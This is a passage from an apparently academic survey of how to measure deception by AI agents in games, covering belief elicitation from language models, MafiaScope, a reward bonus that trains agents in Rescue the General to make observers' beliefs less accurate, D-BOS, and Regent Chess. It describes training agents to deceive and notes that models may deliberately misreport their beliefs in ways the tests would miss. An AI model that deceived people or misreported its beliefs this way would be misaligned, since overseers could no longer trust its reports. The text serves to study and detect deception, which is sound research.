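If T has a probability of 0.30 and F 0.10, c is 0.75. The formula ignores the remaining 0.60, which may belong to a refusal or to the start of an explanation. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.75, even though that model was very unlikely to answer T or F, so a paper should report P(T) + P(F) as well. With three suspects, the experimenter has to ask three questions, and the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. Many companies also do not release token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence as the only measure for their models. However, the token method worked for Pal and colleagues on medical questions where models often refused to state a probability.

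A third method is to ask the model the same question many times. Pal and colleagues draw 100 answers with the model's randomness setting at 1 and use the share that match its answer at setting 0 as its confidence. This works if the model's answers vary in line with its uncertainty. A model that always names its top suspect would get a confidence of 1, even if it assigned that suspect a probability of only 0.4.

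The method used to measure a model's confidence can reverse a result. Pal and colleagues challenged models on answers they had just given and recorded whether the models stuck to those answers. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. They scored this as the rank correlation between confidence and sticking to the answer, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent model and −1 for one that does the opposite. On a set of short factual questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.636 with repeated sampling and −0.891 with token probabilities. Averaged over four sets of questions, however, Gemma 2 9B scored higher with token probabilities (0.761 against 0.573), so neither method is reliably better.

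### Inferring beliefs from votes and moves

Votes and moves are already part of the game, so reading beliefs from them requires nothing extra from the players and doesn't disturb them. But they reveal little about those beliefs. In the betting game, the Bayesian gains as much by folding to a bet as by calling, so she and the nearly trusting opponent may both fold, although their log scores are far apart. Similarly, a vote in Mafia shows whom a player chose, but not how likely the player thinks it is that this person is in the mafia.

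An action with more possible values reveals more about a player's belief. Suppose a player has 100 dollars, wants to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth, and can bet on an event that a market gives probability q. If she believes the probability is p, and p is higher than q, she should stake a share f = (p − q)/(1 − q) of her money. An experimenter can therefore calculate her belief from her stake, using p = q + f(1 − q). If she stakes 13.3 dollars when the market probability is 0.25, her implied belief is 0.35.

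Both calculations assume that the experimenter knows what the player wants. An innocent player may vote with the majority to avoid suspicion, and an informed player may protect a partner. Yamin and colleagues point out that if a player's preferences can depend directly on what she has seen, an experimenter can explain any pattern of actions without attributing any beliefs to her. They therefore let preferences depend only on the action and the true state.

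### A slider for human players

Researchers can record how a person's beliefs change by having her move a slider. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021), 60 participants each watched a simulated robot drive towards one of two targets 20 times. They used the arrow keys to move a slider between 0 (the left target) and 1 (the right target) to show where they thought the robot was heading. Ayub and colleagues criticize earlier work for asking participants only once, midway, since a blind guess is right half the time.

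They define two measures. T is the true target (0 or 1), μ(t) is the slider's position at time t, μ′(t) is its speed, and τ is the length of the drive:

Error = (1/τ) ∫ |T − μ(t)| dt

Confusion = (1/τ) ∫ t |μ′(t)| dt

Both integrals run from 0 to τ. They leave out the first 5% of the time, when participants can only guess, and the last 5%, when the robot's destination is obvious. Confusion gives more weight to later movements, because a participant who is still changing her mind near the end has had plenty of evidence. It counts her movements only from the first time she reverses direction.

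If the slider's position is the participant's probability for the right-hand target, the error is 1 minus the average probability she gave to the true target. This is the improper score from the previous section, so she can lower her expected error by pushing the slider all the way to the more likely side. Squaring the distance inside the integral would give a Brier score and remove this incentive. Confusion doesn't distinguish a participant who is certain from one who has given up, since both leave the slider alone and score 0.

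Half the participants faced a robot that picked its deceptive routes at random, and half faced an adaptive robot that made recently used routes less likely. Both robots' options included driving directly to the target. From the fifth drive on, participants' error was significantly higher with the adaptive robot. Their average error with that robot was 0.57 on the first drive, then stayed between 0.47 and 0.54, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.5 that a slider left in the middle would give. After the first drive, the robot therefore mainly kept people from learning its destination rather than leading them to the wrong one. Ayub and colleagues count both as deception, but measuring the accuracy gap requires a comparison with a straightforward robot, which participants saw only in the practice rounds.

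### How asking can change the game or the answer

Asking players what they believe can change how they play afterwards. A participant who has to estimate the chance that Ben is the saboteur may then watch Ben more closely. With a language model, the question and answer normally stay in the conversation from which it produces its next move. If it has just written "Ben: 0.6", it may accuse Ben to be consistent with that answer. Yamin and colleagues avoid this by asking for beliefs and actions in separate conversations that start from the same evidence. An experimenter cannot do this with a person, but she can ask some groups and not others and compare how they play.

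Players may also misreport their beliefs on purpose. In human experiments, economists often pay participants according to a proper scoring rule, so that honest answers earn the most. Yamin and colleagues note that it is difficult to give a language model a credible incentive of this kind, and that their own tests would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated agent that misreports deliberately. The risk for the accuracy gap is smaller if the experimenter scores only uninformed players, who have no role to conceal, and greater in games where the opponent has secrets of her own.

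### MafiaScope

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a system for questioning language models throughout a game of Mafia without affecting play. Seven agents play, and the game program holds their true roles. After every public statement, the system copies the conversation available to each living agent and adds a question to the copy. It logs the answer, but never adds the question or answer to the conversation the agent uses to play. Agents may have to assign roles with a confidence from 0 to 100, rank the others by suspicion, or predict who suspects them.

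The program checks role guesses against the true roles. For second-order questions, which ask what another agent believes, it compares the agent's prediction with the other agent's own report at the same step. A prediction can therefore count as correct even when that report is unreliable.

Karpov and colleagues report four findings from 30 games in Russian between DeepSeek models:

- In the opening round, 91.6% of role guesses by non-Mafia agents were "Unknown". They correctly identified living Mafia members in 1.5% of assessments, and in 62.5% by round 2.
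- In 722 assessments with a confidence of 80 or more, the average confidence was 89.6% and the accuracy 61.4%.
- Across 5,301 comparisons, agents predicted 1,105 times that another agent suspected them. The other agents' reports showed suspicion 420 times.
- An agent's top suspect just before a vote matched its vote in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), where random voting would have matched 23.5%.

The rise from 1.5% to 62.5% overstates how much the agents worked out. According to an earlier version of the paper, eliminations leave fewer candidates and publicly reveal roles, and the system includes each agent's previous assessment in its next question, which can strengthen an opinion without new evidence. With GPT-4o mini in place of DeepSeek, the corresponding figure levelled off between 21% and 29%, no better than chance. How far predicted suspicion exceeds reported suspicion depends on the confidence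 threshold the researchers set for "suspects", which was 50. In another batch, the ratio of predicted to reported suspicion rose from 1.32 to 3.05 as they raised the threshold from 30 to 70.

The overconfidence is large enough to matter for an accuracy gap, since in Bröcker's terms a 28-point difference between confidence and accuracy adds about 0.08 to the Brier score of those assessments. How much of the error the Mafia players caused is unclear, because nobody compared these games with games against a straightforward agent. The earlier version also reports that a length limit in the 30-game batch cut off 73% of the role assessments partway through, and the researchers had to repair them.

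In one recorded game, the measured effect of the deception depended on how the question was worded. After two Mafia members criticized a player named Gray, another agent, Bailey, moved Gray to the top of its suspicion ranking. In its separate role assessment, Bailey still called Gray a villager, though its confidence fell from 80 to 75. It then voted to eliminate Gray. An experimenter who scored the ranking would conclude that the Mafia had misled Bailey, while one who scored the role assessment would see only a slight effect.

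To check that the questions do not affect play, Karpov and colleagues ran 120 games with them and 120 without. The Mafia won 84 games with the questions and 89 without, a difference well within chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer wins with questions to 7 more, so a moderate effect is still possible. Stronger evidence comes from a search of 113,794 messages in the agents' playing conversations, which found no trace of the private questions.

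The system can also return to a saved vote, replace what the voter said, and let the game continue. The researchers did this for 11 decisions, with 20 versions of each. The villagers won 17 of 60 continuations from randomly chosen decisions, and 9 of 160 from decisions where the voter had chosen an innocent player. The researchers ran each version only once, with the questions switched off, so the results show who won but not how the new wording changed anyone's beliefs.

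### How often the same question gets a different answer

An agent may change its answer because someone has influenced it or because language models produce text partly at random. To measure the random part, Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, with nothing else changed. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same point, 42 (46.7%) disagreed. The earlier version of the paper reports 34.8%, from 40 saved points weighted to match the mix in its games. Between consecutive steps of real play, the top suspect changed 48.7% of the time, so by the earlier figure, roughly 70% of the apparent changes of mind could be random variation.

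The disagreements do not mean that the agents have no beliefs. In the earlier data, they occurred 65% of the time in the opening round, when agents had little reason to prefer one suspect, and 21% of the time in the next. If an agent named suspects at random in proportion to Ann's probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, two of its answers would differ 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 56% of the time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeated questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction, and found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves.

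Random variation in the opponent's answers still makes her look less accurate. If a stated probability varies around an average, the expected Brier score is the score of that average plus the variance. Suppose the Bayesian in the betting game believes 0.75 after a bet but says 0.55 or 0.95 with equal chance. Her score after a bet worsens from 0.1875 to 0.2275. Averaging five independent answers would reduce the added 0.04 to 0.008. The variation leaves the accuracy gap unchanged only if it is the same against both agents, and a deceiver who leaves the opponent unsure may well increase it.

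### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

Pal and colleagues tested whether models act on the probabilities they give. They took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, obtained each model's probability, then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79% of the time, and GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin, so they were able to bet sensibly. Their bets were also fairly consistent with each other, agreeing 85–90% of the time under two different instructions about risk, but they were not consistent with the stated probabilities.

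Part of the discrepancy could be innocent. The models saw the market's probability only when they came to bet, and a sensible bettor might move her estimate towards it. But moving part of the way would make her bet smaller without changing its side. The worked example in the betting prompt, which showed a bet on "Yes", may also have influenced the bets. Good calibration did not guarantee consistency. Calibration was negatively correlated with how closely the bets followed the token probabilities, though with only seven models this is weak evidence.

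Yamin and colleagues later found a smaller gap in stronger models. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation and a decision in another. A model fails their main test if its decision helps to predict the truth even when its stated probability is known, because the model then has information that the stated probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the strict version of this test, but by different amounts. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the truth by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In a second test, decisions in nine of the 16 combinations shifted consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. Only one combination clearly failed this test.

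*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also finds that more capable models come closer to applying a stated decision rule to their stated probability. In games, the stated belief and the chosen move can still disagree, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found in a chess variant with hidden information.

Stated probabilities are better than votes for measuring the accuracy gap. A proper score requires a probability for every hidden state, which a vote does not provide, and a vote also reflects the player's goals. If Ann gives Ben a probability of 0.6 but votes for Cara because everyone else does, Ben has avoided her vote without making her beliefs less accurate. Scoring her vote would wrongly credit him with misleading her.

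The experimenter should still test the stated probabilities against the votes. Suppose Ann says 1/3 for each suspect in every game, but votes for the true saboteur half the time. Her stated probabilities match the base rate, as if the saboteur had concealed everything, but she votes correctly more often than she would by guessing, so she has picked up something. If the votes help predict the true saboteur beyond what the stated probabilities do, those probabilities understate what the opponent knows. The gap may then be too large or too small, depending on whether the understatement is greater against the deceptive agent or the straightforward one.

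Votes are the right evidence for showing that the deceiver changed what the opponent did, rather than what she believed. They are also closer to Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of belief, but applying that definition requires knowing the opponent's payoffs, which in a social deduction game include her reasons for voting with the group.

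## Comparing opponents of deceptive and straightforward agents

Calculating an accuracy gap requires an opponent's beliefs about a deceptive agent and a straightforward one. Aitchison and colleagues trained both kinds of agent in Rescue the General and recorded what the agents' opponents believed. The experiment is small, but it contains every part of the comparison, including those that are easy to get wrong.

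### The game and its two kinds of red agent

One red soldier, one green soldier and four blue soldiers share a map, and each knows its own team but not the others'. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) describe the version they later ran. The map is a 32 by 32 grid, and each agent sees only a small image of its surroundings. It can move, shoot, interact with the general, or call a vote when it is near a dead body or a vote button. A blue soldier who sees another agent approach the general has to judge whether that agent wants to rescue the general or kill him, and the red team benefits if the blue soldier mistakes its soldier for a teammate.

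In one arm of the experiment, red learned from the game's rewards alone. In the other, it also earned a bonus for actions that made other players' beliefs about its role less accurate. Aitchison and colleagues call this Bayesian belief manipulation. They trained four sets of agents in each arm.

### The bonus for lowering an observer's belief

Let P(z) be the probability an observer gives to a soldier having role z, and π_z(a) the probability that a soldier with that role would take action a in the current situation. If the true role is z*, the observer's probability for it after seeing a is, by Bayes' rule,

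P′(z*) = π_z*(a) P(z*) / Σ π_z(a) P(z),

where the sum runs over the roles. Dividing by P(z*) gives the Bayes factor, the number by which the action multiplies her belief in the truth:

ρ = π_z*(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z).

The denominator is the probability she assigned to the action before seeing it. If ρ is above 1, the action made her belief about the soldier more accurate, and if ρ is below 1, it made her belief less accurate. The bonus is −log ρ.

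Suppose a blue soldier believes that a stranger is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The stranger is red, and he runs straight at the general, which red soldiers do 60% of the time in this situation and green and blue soldiers do 10% of the time. The denominator of ρ is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.2, so ρ is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Her probability that he is red rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and his penalty is ln 3 = 1.10. If he does anything else, the likelihoods for red, green and blue are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, so ρ is 0.5. Her probability that he is red falls to 0.1, and his reward is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

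Since −log ρ equals log P(z*) − log P′(z*), each bonus is the drop in the observer's log score for that soldier's role. When the bonuses are added up over a game, the intermediate terms cancel. If the observer's probability for a red soldier's true role starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.1, the bonuses total 0.69 regardless of the values in between, unless the training algorithm discounts later rewards. The bonus therefore measures the change in the observer's belief over time, although the experiment as a whole compares two agents.

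Red's average bonus cannot exceed zero against an observer who knows how each role plays. The average of −log ρ over red's own actions is minus the KL divergence between the way red plays and the way the observer expects an unidentified soldier to play, and a KL divergence is never negative. The red soldier above averages 0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.4 × 0.69 = −0.38. He would average zero if he ran at the general in 10% of cases, as often as everyone else, because his actions would then reveal nothing.

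Red can average more than zero if the observer's idea of red is out of date. If red cuts its rate to 10% while the observer still expects 60%, red averages +0.51 until the observer notices. But if the formula uses the agents' current role policies, the imagined observer notices immediately. The bonus then mostly trains red to conceal its role, not to make blue confident of a wrong one.

### What blue thinks red has seen

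As in the earlier example of the shot at the general, how much an action reveals about red depends on what blue thinks red can see. The bonus relies on second-order theory of mind, because red must calculate ρ from its estimate of blue's estimate. Red acts on what it sees, while blue interprets the action by what she thinks red sees. Red can use that difference to mislead her, so the ceiling of zero no longer holds.

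The bonus thus assumes that blue updates by Bayes' rule and knows how each role plays, and that red can reconstruct blue's view of red's situation. Sane and colleagues show that if each log-likelihood red uses is wrong by at most ε, then after k actions its estimate of blue's belief is wrong by at most 2kε, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all roles. Two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so with an ε of 0.1 the limit guarantees nothing after ten actions. Red may be manipulating beliefs that the real blue agents don't hold, so the experimenter has to check what those agents believe.

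### What blue believed

Aitchison and colleagues report that blue gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 ± 0.08 when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 ± 0.07 when it had not. They give 0.659 for a player with no observations. These averages are geometric means, so their logarithms are average log scores, which are −0.483 against the deceptive red, −0.347 against the red trained without the bonus, and −0.417 with no observations. The accuracy gap between blue's scores against the two reds is 0.136.

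Red's average score also improved, from −8.71 to −7.21, in games where each red agent faced blue agents from all eight training runs. Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive, but green agents did.

At face value, blue learned something about an ordinary red, but its beliefs about a deceptive red ended up less accurate than the base rate. The second result is odd, because the bonus mostly rewards concealment, and concealment cannot push a sound reasoner below the base rate. Red may have exploited blue's ignorance of what red could see. Blue's beliefs may also have lagged behind red's play, which was still changing when Aitchison and colleagues recorded those beliefs during training. Blue would then be in the same position as the observer who still expects 60%. The result could also be due to chance, since 0.659 lies well inside the range of 0.617 ± 0.08.

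### How much eight runs can establish

The ranges for the two arms, 0.537 to 0.697 and 0.637 to 0.777, overlap, but the difference between the arms could still be real. A better test is to divide the difference of 0.09 by its standard error. With four runs in each arm, this ratio has to exceed about 2.4 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio is 1.7 if the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, 0.85 if they are standard errors, and 2.7 if they are 95% confidence intervals that allow for having only four runs. The difference is significant only in the last case.

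Playing more games with the same agents would not help much. All the games from one training run share whatever habits those agents learned, so the number of runs limits the evidence. Even if every run with the bonus had given a lower figure than every run without it, a permutation test would give a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03, because there are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four. On the standard-deviation reading, an experimenter would need about 12 runs in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.09.

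Aitchison and colleagues give no formula for the figure of 0.659, and it is not close to either value calculated here for a blue soldier who has seen nothing. She knows that the other five players are one red, one green and three blue, so she gives each of them a probability of 0.6 of being blue, 0.2 of being red and 0.2 of being green. The geometric mean of her probabilities for the true roles is (0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/5) = 0.39, or 0.45 if the mean includes her own role, which she knows for certain.

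One simple convention does reproduce it, which is to score only beliefs about whether each of the six players is red. The blue soldier is certain about herself, gives 0.8 to "not red" for each of the four other non-red players, and gives 0.2 to "red" for the red soldier. The geometric mean is (1 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2)^(1/6) = 0.659. The match may be a coincidence, and a score based only on who was green would give the same number. If this convention is correct, the results measure how well blue identified one player, not how well she knew all the roles. If she also divides the remaining probability evenly among the other four players, 0.707 corresponds to a probability of 0.28 for the real red soldier and 0.617 to a probability of 0.14, compared with a base rate of 0.20.

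### Separating the deceiver from the opponent it trained with

In each run, blue learned alongside the red agent it faced, so the two arms differ in their blue agents as well as their red ones. Blue agents that trained with a deceptive red had the chance to learn its tricks, which would make the gap smaller than it would be with unprepared opponents. They may also have learned less about recognizing roles in general, because red's behaviour gave them less to learn from, which would make the gap larger. The figures of 0.617 and 0.707 do not show which effect was greater.

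A crossed design can. The experimenter trains one group of opponents against the straightforward agent and another against the deceptive one, stops all learning, and then tests both groups against both agents. In the betting game, the two kinds of training would produce the nearly trusting opponent and the Bayesian. Their average log scores are:

| Opponent's training | Tested against the straightforward agent | Tested against the bluffing agent |
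|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely honest agents | −0.005 | −0.774 |
| The bluffing agent | −0.144 | −0.375 |

If an experiment tests each opponent only against the agent it trained with, it compares −0.005 with −0.375 and reports a gap of 0.370. This doesn't match the gap between the two agents for either opponent in the table, which is 0.769 for the unprepared opponent and 0.231 for the experienced one. The 0.370 is the 0.769 that the unprepared opponent loses to bluffing minus the 0.399 that training recovers. Training also makes the experienced opponent too suspicious of the honest agent, against which it scores 0.139 worse than the unprepared opponent does.

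Readers need the gap in the top row to judge what a deceptive agent would do to people who have never met one. The gap in the bottom row is more relevant to opponents who have had time to adjust.

Agents that train together also adapt to each other's habits, so a blue agent may misread an unfamiliar red even if that red hides nothing. An experimenter should therefore never test an agent with its own training partner. With four runs in each arm, this leaves 12 pairings in each cell where both agents come from the same arm and 16 in each other cell. Each agent appears in several pairings, so the pairings are not independent, and the experimenter still has to estimate uncertainty from the differences between runs.

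Aitchison and colleagues came close to this design. They scored red in games against blue agents from all eight runs, so they had already paired agents across arms. Recording blue's beliefs in those games would have filled all four cells.

Another condition would help to explain the gap. The experimenter stops the deceptive agent from learning and trains a new opponent against it until her beliefs stop improving. Her final accuracy approximates the best that anyone can do with the information the agent reveals. The difference in accuracy between her and an unprepared opponent is due to the unprepared opponent's error, and the difference between her and a similarly trained opponent of the straightforward agent is due to information the deceptive agent withholds, as in the identity for the log score.

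### A later run with a different result

Sane and colleagues trained red agents in Rescue the General with and without the same bonus and got the opposite result for performance. Red won 4.7% of games with the bonus (standard error 1.1 points) and 10.1% without it (4.2 points). The agent also did worse with the bonus in two other games. In a version of Avalon, a social deduction game in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players, it won 24.3% of games with the bonus and 34.3% without. In a coin-collecting game, its average return was −5.31 with the bonus and −4.96 without. Each difference is only about one standard error, so the bonus may have had little effect.

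They attribute the losses to excessive caution, saying that an agent that hides at every step is easy for observers to detect. Their results tables contain wins and returns but not the observers' beliefs, so the results do not test this explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with the formula. If caution marks a soldier as red, cautious actions have a ρ above 1, and the bonus penalizes them. The explanation could still be right if red's model of its observers was poor. But red may equally have hidden well and spent too little time hunting the general. The win rates are consistent with both explanations, but blue's beliefs against a red with the bonus should be more accurate under the first and less accurate under the second.

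The paper's own method, D-BOS, has no bonus for deception. The agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and learns from experience how much game reward tends to follow from different beliefs. It then shifts its policy towards actions that lead, over the next k steps, to beliefs with a high expected reward. If being recognized leads to higher reward, the agent should reveal its role. In Rescue the General, red won 20.5% of games with k = 3 (standard error 13.8 points) but only 6.6% with k = 5, which the paper attributes to errors accumulating in the agent's estimates of the observers' beliefs. The clearest improvement was in Avalon, where a version that estimated each observer's view separately won 55.7% of games (standard error 4.8 points), against 34.3% (3.2 points) for an agent without shaping.

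Averaging over all observers could hide what such an agent does. A spy in Avalon may want the loyal players to misjudge it and another spy to recognize it. If it succeeds at both, the average accuracy may hardly change. The gap should therefore be measured only for the opponents, as it was for the blue agents in the first experiment, or reported separately for each observer.

Sane and colleagues also prove a result that supports measuring beliefs. Suppose an observer has a fixed response to each role and weights these responses by how likely she thinks each role is. In a given situation, the agent's policy can then affect her actions only through her beliefs, so a complete record of those beliefs captures all of its influence. But the responses are not fixed when both sides are still learning. After training with a dangerous red, blue might start shooting strangers on sight without becoming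 any better or worse at telling who is red. Sane and colleagues note that their agents adapted to one another during training, and leave open how well the strategies would work against unfamiliar opponents.

### Choosing the straightforward agent

Even without the bonus, an agent trained on the game's rewards may deceive whenever doing so increases them. Green learned to deceive without a bonus, and D-BOS searches for whatever beliefs bring the most game reward. Comparing such an agent with one that has the bonus therefore measures the effect of the bonus, which is worth knowing but doesn't show how much the second agent deceives overall.

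The choice of baseline can matter a lot in the betting game. Suppose the deceptive agent bets every hand, and opponents know the strategy of whichever agent they face. An opponent gets a log score of 0 against an honest baseline agent, and the gap is 0.693. If the baseline agent has itself learned to bluff with a third of its weak hands, the opponent scores −0.375 against it, and the gap shrinks to 0.318, so the comparison misses more than half of the deception.

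An experimenter could train the baseline agent in a version of the game where every player's role is public. The agent would have no reason to hide its role, so any concealment in its later play would be accidental. But it would also have learned to play against opponents who always know its role. A red agent might then start shooting as soon as it saw a blue soldier, because waiting had never helped it in training.

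One could also reverse the bonus and reward the agent with log ρ, so that it gets more reward for making its role obvious. This estimates how accurate blue's beliefs could become if red cooperated. The resulting gap would be larger, but it would count ordinary reticence as deception, since a soldier who doesn't advertise his team would score badly compared with one who does. The agent might also neglect the general in order to reveal its role.

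A third approach keeps the agent's goal but removes its ability to reason about the opponent's beliefs. The agent cannot plan to mislead the opponent, though its actions may still do so by accident. This ability is hard to remove from a neural network, which may learn to exploit its opponents' beliefs without a component designed for that. Removing it is much easier in a simulation where the experimenter specifies how each agent reasons.

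### Deceiving an opponent who reasons less deeply

Alon and colleagues build such simulations, numbering agents by depth of mentalizing. An agent at level −1 follows its own payoffs and has no model of the other player. An agent at level 0 assumes that the other player is at level −1 and infers its goals from its actions. An agent at level 1 also models the beliefs that a level 0 opponent forms about it. The level −1 agent can serve as the straightforward agent and the level 1 agent as the deceiver. The opponent stays at level 0 with the same initial beliefs in both arms, which avoids the problem with Rescue the General.

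Their ultimatum game, in which the deceiver poses as a random sender, is one example. The other is a game with opposed interests. A row player picks the top or bottom row of a table while a column player picks left, middle or right. The number in the chosen cell is what the row player wins and the column player loses. There are two possible tables, and chance picks one for all 12 rounds:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
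|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player knows the table half the time, and the column player never does. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, because a single payoff could reveal the table.

A level −1 row player who knows that the game uses table 1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. The top row then averages 2 and the bottom row 2/3, so it almost always plays top. With table 2, it almost always plays bottom. A row player who doesn't know the table plays both rows equally often. By Bayes' rule, the column player therefore raises her probability for table 1 from 0.5 to 0.75 after seeing one top, and to 0.9 after three in a row. She learns to choose the middle column, where she loses nothing.

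A level 1 row player in the same position opens with bottom, as an honest player would with table 2. The column player's probability for table 1 falls to 0.25. After one move, her log score is −1.39 against the deceiver, compared with −0.29 against the straightforward player, a gap of 1.10. As her confidence in table 2 grows, she moves to the left column, where she would lose nothing if she were right, but she is wrong and loses 4. The difference between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points in the simulations, and the largest possible difference in one round is 8.

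Alon and colleagues measure the damage in two ways. The first is their test for a false belief, that some wrong type seems at least as likely as the true one, which has to hold throughout a deceptive phase. The second is regret, the difference between the reward the victim gets and the one she would get if she reasoned deeply enough to see through the deceiver. She can't calculate this, because it requires the very reasoning she lacks. They therefore estimate it by

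estimated regret = actual reward − the reward she expected given her beliefs.

In the table game, once the column player is convinced, she expects about 0 from the left column but gets −4, so the estimate is about −4 per round.

If an opponent's beliefs are correct given what she has seen, her rewards will match her expectations on average. A persistent average shortfall points to an error in her beliefs, but this test doesn't detect information that an agent merely withholds. For example, the Bayesian in the betting game gets exactly what she expects on average, even though bluffing has lowered her log score by 0.375. The false-belief test has nearly the opposite weakness, because it counts mere ignorance as a false belief.

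They also require that the deceptive policy earn at least as much as any other and that the deceiver reason more deeply than the victim. The requirement about reasoning depth excludes a bluff between two equally sophisticated poker players, even if it works. The accuracy gap has no such requirement, so it would count the bluff as deception.

Alon and colleagues also match the deceptive row player with a column player at level 2, who expects a level 1 opponent. She takes an opening move of bottom as a sign of table 1, identifies the table correctly and chooses the right-hand column, where she wins 2. The same deceiver therefore produces a false belief in one opponent and a true belief in another. The remaining pairing would be a level 2 column player against an honest row player. Because she expects deception, she should mistake an honest top in table 1 for a deceptive top in table 2. She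 would then be less accurate against the honest player than against the deceiver, making the accuracy gap negative.

### When the victim notices that something is wrong

A level 0 victim cannot work out what a level 1 deceiver is doing, but she can notice that none of the opponents she knows would behave this way. The ℵ-IPOMDP framework gives her two tests. In the first, she simulates 200 possible histories of the game so far for each type of opponent she can imagine, compresses each history with gzip, and checks whether the real history compresses about as well. If a supposedly random sender keeps repeating the same low offer, the real history compresses too well. In the second, she checks whether her total reward falls within the range of the simulated totals.

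A type that fails either test is ruled out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the player stops acting on her beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game she refuses every further offer, which hurts both players. In the table game, where payoffs are hidden and only the test of behaviour is available, she chooses the row whose worst payoff is highest.

The deceiver can predict when the tests will fail, so the threat of refusal changes its behaviour. In the ultimatum game, it still poses as a random sender but has to vary its offers and make some generous ones. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against a sender that wants to keep at least a tenth of the money, the best settings roughly doubled the receiver's average reward from 0.1 per round. A sender that insists on half usually triggered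 the alarm early. This left the receiver with less than 0.1 per round at most settings, but it also cut the sender's reward sharply.

A belief score could miss most of this improvement. The sender still passes itself off as random, and the receiver still thinks random offers are the best explanation until the alarm goes off. She loses less, although her belief is no more accurate. After the alarm, she knows that all of her hypotheses are wrong, but she can't report this if the experimenter makes her divide her probability among the listed types. Adding "none of these" to the list would let the score reflect this.

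The alarm also goes off against honest opponents. When the receiver faced a sender whose offers were random, even lenient settings reduced her average reward from 0.5 to about 0.4. The probability of a false alarm stayed below one half with the most lenient settings and approached 1 with the strictest. An experimenter therefore also has to count alarms against the straightforward agent. If half the senders were deceptive, and the alarm flagged all of them and half of the honest ones, a third of the alarms would be false.

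## Wrong beliefs without a deceiver

A player's beliefs can end up less accurate than the base-rate guess even though nobody is trying to mislead her. The most detailed example comes from Regent Chess, a chess variant in which a language model must work out which enemy piece secretly counts as the king. The model plays against a fixed program that does not represent the model's beliefs. Joshi, who designed the game, reports the first results in *Confident at the moment of action*.

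### A crown that moves in secret

A player wins Regent Chess by capturing the opponent's Regent, the piece that holds the crown (royal status). Each king holds the crown at the start. From the fourth turn on, a player may secretly transfer the crown to any of her other pieces without using up her turn, and may do so again after 15 more moves. A king without the crown is an ordinary piece that can stay in check, and losing it doesn't end the game.

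Both players see the whole board, so they have some evidence about where the crown is. A king can castle only while it holds the crown, and it can ignore a check only when it doesn't. The software announces every check on the original king, whether or not that king holds the crown. A player can therefore attack the king to see how her opponent reacts, and the opponent can mislead her by defending a king that no longer holds the crown.

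Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, describes how the program plays. It looks one move ahead and picks at random among its three best moves. It transfers the crown when its Regent comes under attack. If that doesn't happen first, it makes its first transfer on a move chosen at random from its fourth to its twelfth. It tends to crown well-defended, inconspicuous pieces. The program therefore conceals the crown, but no part of this policy is designed to suggest a wrong piece.

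On each turn, the model receives the position and returns a move. In the same response, it gives probabilities for the pieces it rates most likely to be the Regent, and a single remaining probability for all the others combined.

### One correct capture in 62

Joshi ran 20 games with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, and then another 60. In these games, the model captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 0.5 probability of being the Regent. One of them was the Regent (0 of 22 in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second). A calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times on average.

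At captures in the first batch, the model's Brier score was 0.1445. A uniform guess, which gives the same probability to every piece the program has left, scored 0.0203. The model's score was about seven times as bad (95% interval roughly 4 to 16 times). The second batch gave almost the same ratio.

Captures are a biased sample because players capture exposed pieces and the program tends to keep the crown on protected ones, so a captured piece is less likely to be the Regent than one chosen at random. This helps to explain why so few captures hit the Regent, but not why the model was so confident that they would. The model chose the captures itself and could see the position, so it should have allowed for the exposure and stated low probabilities. The deficit also appears without this bias. When Joshi scored every piece the model named on every turn from ply 8 (a ply is one move by one player),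 the model's Brier score was worse than the uniform guess by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

The confident captures account for about 99% of the difference from the uniform guess at capture time. Joshi argues that general overconfidence would have spread the errors more evenly, so the failure must be more specific. That inference is weak because the Brier score squares the errors. With 14 pieces left, a wrong uniform guess adds 0.005 to the score and a wrong guess at 0.75 adds 0.56, so confident mistakes will make up most of the total for any overconfident player. Joshi also notes that this model ranked as the worst calibrated of 15 on ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence on unrelated tasks. General overconfidence may therefore be enough to explain the result.

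Joshi scored four more configurations, but only on their confident captures:

| Configuration | Correct confident captures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
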